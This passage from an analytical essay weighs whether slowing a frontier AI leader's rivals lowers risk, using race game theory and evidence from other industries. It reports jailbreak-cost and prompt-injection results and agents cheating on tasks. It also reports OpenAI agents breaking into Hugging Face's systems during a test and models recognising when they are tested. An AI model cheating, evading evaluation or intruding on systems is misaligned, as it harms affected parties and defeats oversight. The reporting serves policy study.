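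In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race. He adds that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because people who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership and others see a sales pitch. Karpf is willing to call Amodei the "less-bad-AI-guy" next to Altman and Musk. That is a judgement of character, and we would need separate evidence to draw conclusions about Anthropic's security or testing.

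The founding histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggest that developers' judgements also contradict each other. If three developers each believe they are the safest, at least two are wrong. A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals is therefore poor evidence, even when it is sincere.

Former employees have less to gain, though they may have grievances. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He has seen both from the inside, but according to NPR he gave no reason to prefer one.

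Evaluators are more independent, but they still need companies to give them access. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. RAND's *Canary* describes a joint project with METR that is funded by philanthropy. Such funding makes an evaluator less dependent on the companies, but it doesn't help if a company can withdraw access after a bad report.

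Even people with no product to sell can interpret the same event in opposite ways. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and argues that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones. It disclaims any special expertise in AI, while Cotra saw the evidence first-hand, so her account of what the agents did deserves more weight. Her first-hand knowledge doesn't settle how close the attack came to a takeover, which is much harder to establish.

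### Differences that don't depend on trust

Developers can differ in safety even when the people judging them are biased, and some differences show up when outsiders run the same test on everyone. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four models in the same way and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as a method that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58, and finding one that worked only for cyberattacks cost $24. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures apply to an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker could do better.

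Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how models behave as agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it rates. Its researchers wrote a study of attacks on AI agents, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. But there is no obvious sign that it favours Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that hidden instructions succeeded in 94.3 per cent of attacks on one Nvidia model, compared with 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

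| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Rated by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Overall safety score, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | Future of Life Institute |
| Existential safety, July 2026 | D+ | D+ | D | F | Future of Life Institute |
| Planning, July 2025 | 14% | 0% | 26% | 0% | AI Lab Watch |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | under $300 | $58 | FAR.AI |
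| Cheating on tasks, late 2026 (lower is better) | 4.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% to 62.8% | 50.9% | Gray Swan |

xAI is at or near the bottom of every row, and the methods are different enough that this probably reflects weaker safety practice. The order of the other three changes with the measure. Google's two results for cheating, for Gemini 4 Neon and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, are also much further apart than the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. One model's score can be a bad guide to its developer.

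The best-documented gap is therefore with a company that doesn't currently look likely to arrive first, which limits how much the gap matters for rF. If a rival that accounts for 10 per cent of the rivals' chance of arriving first is 0.10 more dangerous than the others, it raises rF by only 0.01. The gap may justify making xAI improve its safeguards, but it is a poor reason to slow OpenAI or Google.

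### How much confidence the decision needs

Let q be the probability that the leader is the worse developer. Suppose that the gap between rL and rF is 0.10 whichever way it goes, and that slowing the rivals raises p by 0.2, say from 0.6 to 0.8. If the leader is worse, the measure adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the risk. If the leader is safer, it takes 0.02 away. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the expected change through selection:

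**Change in R = 0.2 × 0.10 × (2q − 1)**

| Probability that the leader is worse (q) | Expected change in R |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | −0.012 |
| 0.4 | −0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.004 |
| 0.8 | +0.012 |

If the person deciding has no idea which developer is worse, slowing the rivals doesn't change the risk on average. Being slightly confident doesn't help much either, because a real measure will have other effects. Suppose that slowing the rivals also adds 0.005 to the risk, perhaps by making the leader complacent. It then lowers the total risk only if the person deciding is more than 62.5 per cent confident that the leader is safer (q below 0.375). If the side effect is 0.01, the required confidence rises to 75 per cent, and at 0.02 even certainty isn't enough.

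The gap may also be larger in one direction. Suppose the leader is 0.20 more dangerous than its rivals if it is worse, but only 0.05 less dangerous if it is safer. The break-even value of q is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2, so slowing the rivals makes sense only if we are more than 80 per cent confident that the leader is safer, before counting any side effects. This could apply to a leader with good safety practice whose intentions nobody can check.

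The same arithmetic shows that the leader's own opinion is weak evidence. If a leader would call its rivals worse 95 per cent of the time when they were, and 90 per cent of the time when they weren't, its saying so would move q from 0.5 to about 0.49 and improve the expected result of slowing the rivals by about 0.0005. An outside evaluation that picked the safer developer 70 per cent of the time, and favoured the leader, would move q to 0.3 and improve the result by 0.008, about 15 times as much.

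It can therefore be better to investigate first. Starting from q = 0.5, someone who could find out for certain which developer is worse would slow the rivals only if the leader proved safer. That would happen half the time and save 0.02, so the knowledge is worth 0.01 on average. Waiting has a drawback if the lead may change in the meantime, but a few weeks of testing would often be short compared with a restraint that lasts for years.

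### Signs of a bad judgement

A common mistake is to judge a developer on every criterion using evidence about only one. The $58 jailbreak is good evidence that Grok 4.5 had weak safeguards against misuse, but it is not evidence of what xAI's owner would do with powerful AI. An overall grade can mislead in the same way. Anthropic scored higher overall than OpenAI, but both got the same grade for existential safety. Anyone who cites the overall score to argue that OpenAI is more likely to lose control of its models has to explain why those grades were equal.

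Evidence that comes only from the judge's own side is also a bad sign. A case for slowing OpenAI that relies on Anthropic's system cards and the opinions of Anthropic's founders may be correct, but a false case could rest on the same kind of evidence. A fair judge should be able to name something that counts against the favoured developer, such as the fact that Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for three months.

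Finally, a judge should be able to say what would change the verdict. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Somebody who thinks OpenAI is worse than Anthropic could say now which audit findings would reverse that view, for example that Anthropic takes longer to notice a breach or lets more staff copy its weights. If no finding would reverse it, the verdict is probably based on loyalty or dislike, and q should stay close to 0.5.

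## How rivalry changes the care developers take in formal models

The arithmetic so far has left out how competition changes developers' incentives to take care. Researchers have studied this effect with simple games in which developers choose between speed and safety. The games don't measure how large the effect is at real companies, but they help identify the conditions under which rivalry lowers safety. Their results conflict on some points that matter for choosing a restraint.

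### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an AI race that many later models build on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it dreads a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

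Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs of this game, and they give the second team two options:

- overtake, and expect s − Δ
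- stay behind, and expect (1 − e) × s

Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it goes exactly that far:

**Leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1**

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

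This formula, from the original paper, describes one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The game has other equilibria with less safety, down to 0.2 in this example, because a team that expects to lose can set its safety recklessly low without harming itself. The leader then has to lower its safety too. Δ/e is the safest of these equilibria, and the only one that remains if the second team never picks a level at which winning would leave it worse off than losing.

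The lead here is measured as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. If that delay is ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months, and with e = 0.5 the leader needs a five-month lead to be fully safe. With a one-month lead, it would choose a safety level of 0.2.

The result assumes that every precaution slows the developer down. If some precautions don't, or if they help sell the product, a developer will keep them however close the race is. The formula assigns a safety level of zero to a leader with no lead, which is too pessimistic. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be only weeks apart, and FAR.AI still found their safeguards hard to break. The model is therefore a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

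The leader also always wins in this version, so p is 1 and there is no selection effect, only the incentive effect.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides each team's capability, which can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

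| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the risk mainly because it narrows the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so with μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The paper concludes that getting groups to merge would usually help.

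Information about rivals' progress does harm because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, whereas a team that doesn't know has to base its precautions on how close rivals are on average.

Both results have exceptions, which the paper's abstract leaves out. When enmity is low and skill matters less, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 56 per cent when they know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0 per cent for two teams to 1.3 per cent for five. This is because only teams that know they are weak cut corners in this case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

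The model therefore only weakly supports the general claim that having fewer competitors is safer. The claim holds when the teams know how close the race is, which is roughly true of companies that publish test scores every few weeks but hide their internal models.

### When rivals think the leader is worse

All the teams in the original model have the same enmity, and one team is more dangerous than another only if it chooses less safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity in a footnote as a possible refinement but don't work it out. The derivation below extends their model and is not one of their results.

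Let eF be the second team's enmity towards the leader, and eL the leader's enmity towards the second team. The second team still compares s − Δ with (1 − eF) × s, so the leader can set s no higher than Δ/eF. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect this limit. The second team could win only by being less safe, so the leader prefers winning whatever the value of eL.

**Leader's safety = Δ ÷ eF, up to a maximum of 1**

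It is therefore the follower's dread of the leader that squeezes the leader's safety. With a lead of 0.2, the result is:

| Follower's enmity towards the leader (eF) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 80% |

A leader that its rivals distrust is forced to take less care than a trusted leader with the same lead, even if the distrust is mistaken. Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, for example, would have pushed DeepMind towards haste whether or not he had good reason for it.

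Enmity in this sense covers what a rival would do with a working AI. A follower may instead think that the leader is careless. Suppose it believes that, at any given safety level, the leader is only 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the follower would be. With e = 0.5, staying behind is now worth 0.5 × 0.8 × s = 0.4 × s to the follower, and it will overtake unless s is at most 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33. The follower's opinion alone lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.33.

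In the running example with the worse leader, if its rivals' distrust raised rL from 0.30 to 0.35, R would rise from 0.26 to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.29, even though everyone's chance of arriving first stayed the same. People who accuse a frontrunner and then start a competitor to it may be adding to the danger in this way.

When the leader has several rivals, each one limits the leader's safety level, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose full precautions take ten months. A domestic rival is one month behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a foreign rival is seven months behind with an enmity of 1. The foreign rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.7, but the domestic rival would allow only 0.2. However much people fear the foreign rival, slowing it further would then add nothing to the leader's safety.

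The extension also suggests that a restraint could backfire. Denying rivals chips might widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but if the rivals took this as proof that the leader wants to dominate them, and the enmity eF rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.375. The restraint helps only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity.

A windfall clause, which Bova and colleagues study, can also reduce enmity. Under the clause, every developer promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is less bad if the winner must spend part of the prize on causes the loser also values. If the winner gives away half, and the loser likes the causes as much as a win of its own, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. If the loser regards the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, safety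 rises only to 0.64.

They also found that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Making the winner pay is harder, since a company that controlled the world's most powerful AI might be able to ignore a contract.

### When the leader may pause

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers choose only once, whereas real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The paper appeared in September, shortly after Amodei called for pacing the frontier.

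At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end their profits. The hazard may be constant or may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. It persists during a pause until the threshold catches up.

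The two central patterns of behaviour are racing and pacing. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed g and run no risk. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race on for a while, but it may also slow down or pause until its rival or the threshold catches up.

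In this model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. The follower therefore always races, because it can raise its own profit and reduce the leader's without adding any danger. Only the leader can lower the hazard, by giving up some of its lead. That can be worthwhile if the follower will then join it in pacing. If safety is too far behind, the wait is too long and the leader races forever.

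Which pattern can last depends on how large the hazard is compared with the profit from going faster. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. There are two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Even if both firms race, the extra growth is worth more to them than the safety they lose.
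- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace from the threshold and 0.345 if both race. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have had from racing all along. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to keep a profit-seeking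 firm from slowing down first.

So in the middle range, each firm's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. An announcement that both firms believe could get them to slow down instead of racing, even if their payoffs stay the same. If only one firm believed it, that firm would slow down and fall behind without any benefit.

Higher risk, faster safety progress and more patience all favour pacing. But a risk that counts as low in the model may still be high for society, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. With the cutoffs above, firms would race for ever at a constant hazard of 0.4, which means a one-in-three chance of disaster in each unit of time. A society that would lose far more than those profits would want them to stop at a much lower hazard. If the firms cared about some of the wider losses, they would pace more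 readily.

This model assumes that neither firm is more dangerous than the other, because the hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold and not on whose model is there. The same assumption leads to the result that followers may race freely. But a follower with weak safeguards could well cause a disaster while still behind the leader, and letting it catch up wouldn't be harmless then. The $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 gives some reason to suspect this could happen. If the follower were the safer firm, there would be a further reason to let it catch up.

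The model also casts some doubt on whether a wider lead makes the leader more careful. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to let it catch up straight away. They don't study an outside ban that slows the follower, but if a ban had the same effect, it would weaken the leader's reason to pause. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a wider lead gave the leader more room for safety.

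### Why hidden models make restraint harder

In the model so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for a fixed time, L, until its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace development gains (1 − g) × L of extra capability before its rival notices. The rival can race in response, but it never makes up that difference.

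Below the lower cutoff no delay is short enough for pacing to last, and above the upper one pacing can survive any delay. In between, it lasts only if L is short enough. With the values used above and a constant hazard, their formulas give:

| Hazard | Longest secret period at which pacing can last |
|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.10 | Any |

The time units are arbitrary, but the limit is about 15 times longer at a hazard of 0.90 than at 0.55. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need to learn what is happening in each other's laboratories far more quickly than firms that see a severe one. Even at the highest hazard in the table, joint racing is still possible once there is a delay, so secrecy can also sustain a bad equilibrium.

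This seems to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can cut its precautions, and the rival cannot respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, firms don't cheat because they expect their rivals to respond. Information about capabilities is therefore more likely to help when developers have some agreement to protect, and to do harm when they have none.

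Fudenberg and Koh think that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay before a hidden speed-up is discovered. In their model, though, the rival has to find out. An evaluator who reported the speed-up confidentially, and only to a government, would deter it only if the government was prepared to act. Amodei's proposal for employee-like access would therefore deter hidden speed-ups only if rivals learned of them or a government was prepared to act.

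### When copying success spreads unsafe play

Some researchers doubt that developers calculate their best move. In evolutionary game theory, players in a large population start with different habits and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use this method in *To regulate or not* to model a race between teams that always take precautions and teams that never do.

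Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones (here s is a speed, not a safety level) and save the cost of precautions. But an unsafe team loses everything with probability pr. If the race is short and the final prize far outweighs the profits along the way, we can ignore everything except the prize. Call the value of two safe teams sharing it, per unit of time, 1 for each. The other outcomes follow:

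- Two unsafe teams finish sooner and share the prize, so each expects (1 − pr) × s.
- An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize and expects 2 × (1 − pr) × s.
- The safe team in that pairing gets almost nothing.

Everyone is better off safe when 1 > (1 − pr) × s, or pr > 1 − 1/s. Safe habits spread more easily than unsafe ones only if a safe team's total results against safe and unsafe opponents exceed an unsafe team's. That requires 1 > 3 × (1 − pr) × s, or pr > 1 − 1/(3s).

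If unsafe teams are 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds for pr are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams learn to be safe without any rule. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and the teams are better off for it. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe work spreads although safe work would be better for all. At pr = 0.6, two unsafe teams get 0.6 each, while two safe ones would get 1 each. But an unsafe team facing a safe one gets 1.2, which is more than safe teams get, so others copy it.

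Threatening to retaliate doesn't help in a short race. If a team starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move, the unsafe team still wins the prize, so both thresholds stay where they were. Adding teams makes matters worse because it raises the chance that at least one team is unsafe and wins. The dilemma zone grows, and the zone where safety spreads on its own disappears.

The length of the race matters even more. If the prize is so distant that profits along the way matter more than winning it, safe habits usually spread by themselves, and the remaining problem is that teams are too cautious. The advice for a short race is then reversed. Developers who expect powerful AI within a few years are closer to the short race, but people who expect it in 2050 could draw the opposite advice from the same model.

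In these models, one developer can be worse than another because it cuts corners, but any team can start or stop doing so, and the same incentives act on all of them. The models don't include developers with lasting bad intentions.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Safe teams lose the prize because they are slower, so an obvious remedy is to slow the unsafe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) models a race in which some safe teams give up some of their own speed to slow any opponent that was unsafe in the last round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. In the dilemma zone this reduces unsafe play, most of all when the sanction slows the team that imposes it only a little and slows its target a lot. A sanction that slows both teams equally can also work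 if it is strong enough.

Below the lower threshold, a powerful sanction that takes little to impose also suppresses risks that the teams would have been right to take. The researchers call this over-regulation, but whether that judgment is right depends heavily on who gets hurt. At a 30 per cent chance of disaster, an unsafe pair's payoff is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, slightly better than the safe pair's 1, so unsafe work counts as the better outcome. That may be reasonable if a disaster means a failed product, but it would be absurd if a disaster killed people who had no share in the prize. Han and colleagues found that the short-race result doesn't change when the racers share the losses, but their measure of welfare doesn't include outsiders.

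Rewards, in which safe teams help other safe teams work faster, avoid over-regulation because they don't stop any team from taking a worthwhile risk. If a safe team gives up half a unit of speed to give a safe opponent one unit, it does better than unsafe teams when pr is above 0.67, compared with 0.78 for ordinary safe teams. But teams that give help lose out to safe teams that accept it and give none, and sanctions work at least as well in most of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

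The result on sanctions doesn't support slowing the leader's rivals. The sanction falls on teams for being unsafe, and unsafe teams are faster in this model, so it will often fall on the leader. The paper mentions that some developers may want to slow a competitor just to gain an advantage, for example by a cyberattack, but it leaves such cases out. The model also doesn't cover a government denying chips to every company but the leader.

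Voluntary pledges make it possible to sanction some developers without knowing the level of risk. In the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two teams can agree to be safe before they race. An opponent or an institution can slow down a team that breaks its promise, but a team that openly refuses to promise is free to take risks. When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse come to dominate. When it is moderate, the most successful teams promise, keep their word and punish those that break theirs. They also stop taking precautions when an opponent won't promise, so the opponent can't easily beat them by refusing.

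The scheme needs a workable punishment for teams that promise and then cheat, because those teams can survive when punishing them is too burdensome. When four of the large developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause, nobody was in a position to slow them down in response. Letting developers refuse the pledge is also safe only if those that refuse bear the losses from their own disasters. If a disaster would hit everyone, a pledge that the most reckless developer hasn't joined doesn't solve the problem.

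### Binding a few well-connected developers

In the models above, each team is equally likely to compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled the same race on networks where a few teams have many connections and most have few. They found that teams in the dilemma zone behaved unsafely less often than when all teams were equally connected, although some regulation was still needed.

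They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, converting these few shifted many of the others towards safety, because developers copy successful neighbours and a well-connected developer competes with more of them. In a long race, making only the most connected of about 1,000 developers permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe too. This also happened where taking risks would have been better for the group.

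This is the closest any of these models comes to supporting a rule for a few large developers. But the developers differ in their connections, not in how dangerous they are, and the best connected need not be the most capable. The effect also depends on the best-connected developers earning more in total. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. Other companies might not want to copy a frontier leader that lost customers by obeying a strict rule, and with only a handful of companies at the frontier, averages over a population of 1,000 are an unreliable guide to what the others would do.

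## What evidence there is that competition lowers safety

The formal models mostly predict that close competition makes developers less careful, but they assume that safety takes time and that finishing first is rewarded. We therefore need observations to tell whether people really cut corners under competition. The best measurements come from fields outside AI where many teams do the same job and the quality of their work can be scored.

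### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Being first brings more credit, so teams worry about being "scooped". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to examine whether the most contested projects were also the most rushed.

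They measured each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race between teams than those at the 10th. Scientists finished these high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a median structure to roughly the 24th percentile. The quality scores measure how well a structure fits the experimental data, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

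Hill and Stein tested whether the difficulty of solving important proteins could explain the result. Adjusting for complexity barely changed their estimates. Quality also fell less steeply with potential in publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty explained the result, the decline should have been just as steep in these groups. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields thought they faced. Those who expected strong competition chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

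The penalty for losing these races is fairly mild. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scooped teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. Many race models give the whole prize to the winner, but teams evidently rush even when the losers keep much of the reward. AI developers might therefore rush even if second place were still very profitable.

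Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, at about $120,000 each. An AI disaster couldn't be repaired by redoing the work. That prospect could make AI developers more careful than biologists, or the same haste could do much more harm, and we can't determine which from the protein data.

### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Private garages in New York State test cars for emissions at a price the state sets. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails them risks losing their repair business. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.09 points after they adjusted for the car, its mileage and the neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so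 for each extra competitor, stations passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Several details suggest that competition caused the leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was larger for older cars, whose tests are easier to fake, and small for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. New stations were also more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition. This gives slight support to the view that a leader's rivals are less careful, though a new garage looking for its first customers is very different from a large AI company such as Google.

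Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile. The government there decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area, so the researchers could follow the same company before and after a competitor arrived. They used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. A competitor's entry raised the overall pass rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so inspectors rejected about half as many cars for polluting. Air pollution rose by about 20 per cent.

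The effect was strongest where the incumbent had been a monopoly, and further competitors increased it only a little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most garages may have lowered their standards long before another competitor opened. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many inspection companies, they found almost no effect either.

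If AI developers behave like Chilean inspectors, most of the harm comes when the first serious competitor appears, so slowing one of several rivals would make the leader barely more careful. This fits badly with the models in which every increase in the lead adds some safety, and it suggests that a partial restraint may not have a proportionate effect.

AI developers mostly test their own products, so carmakers are a closer comparison than garages, which certify other people's cars. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used real-world emissions data, which are more reliable than laboratory results because Volkswagen's cars could detect a test and behave differently. The researchers found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer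 could choose instead.

### When competition makes things safer

Competition can also improve safety. It depends mainly on whether customers can see the danger and whether they are the ones who would suffer.

The Chilean inspections covered both emissions and road safety, and pass rates for both rose by about five percentage points after a competitor entered. Pollution got worse, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on accidents. They suggest that drivers learn about faulty brakes even if the inspector passes the car, and then repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have less reason to fix high emissions, because other people breathe most of the smog. The evidence on accidents is weaker than that on pollution, since crashes have many causes and a small effect would be easy to miss.

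Other markets fit the same pattern. Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that larger markets have better newspapers and more high-quality restaurants per person. Readers and diners can judge these for themselves. But they also cite a study of credit rating agencies, whose paying customers were the companies they rated. The entry of a third agency led to higher ratings and less accurate information for investors.

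For AI, this suggests that competition will improve some kinds of safety and weaken others. A business that buys a coding agent will notice if the agent deletes its files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. The business can't easily tell whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, or whether it might break into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The business also wouldn't bear most of the harm, and it might be annoyed by safeguards that sometimes block legitimate requests.

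The disasters behind rL and rF are mostly of this second kind. An improvement in how reliable and polite a model is for its users is therefore weak evidence that its developer has become more careful about losing control of it.

### Shortened tests and early releases

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

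Competition wasn't the only reason testers had trouble keeping up. Good tests now need much more computing power, and models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them. The head of one testing company said that to build a harder test of hacking skill responsibly, his team would have to buy information about undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers would therefore have struggled even if release dates had stayed the same.

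The most specific case is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for the new o3 model. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the models' growing power called for more caution. When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

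These accounts all come from one newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is still fairly good evidence because eight people are harder to dismiss than one, and they described worse tests as well as shorter ones. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, though. A company that releases a new model every few weeks can reuse some of what it learned about the previous one, and it couldn't spend six months testing each. But competition may be part of the reason releases are so frequent.

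The evidence from December 2025 shows competitive pressure more clearly than it shows any loss of safety. Two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "Code Red" and moved resources into improving ChatGPT, as Fortune (2025) reports. He delayed other projects, including advertising. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes a report by The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward to the 9th because of competitive pressure. OpenAI's executives denied rushing the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

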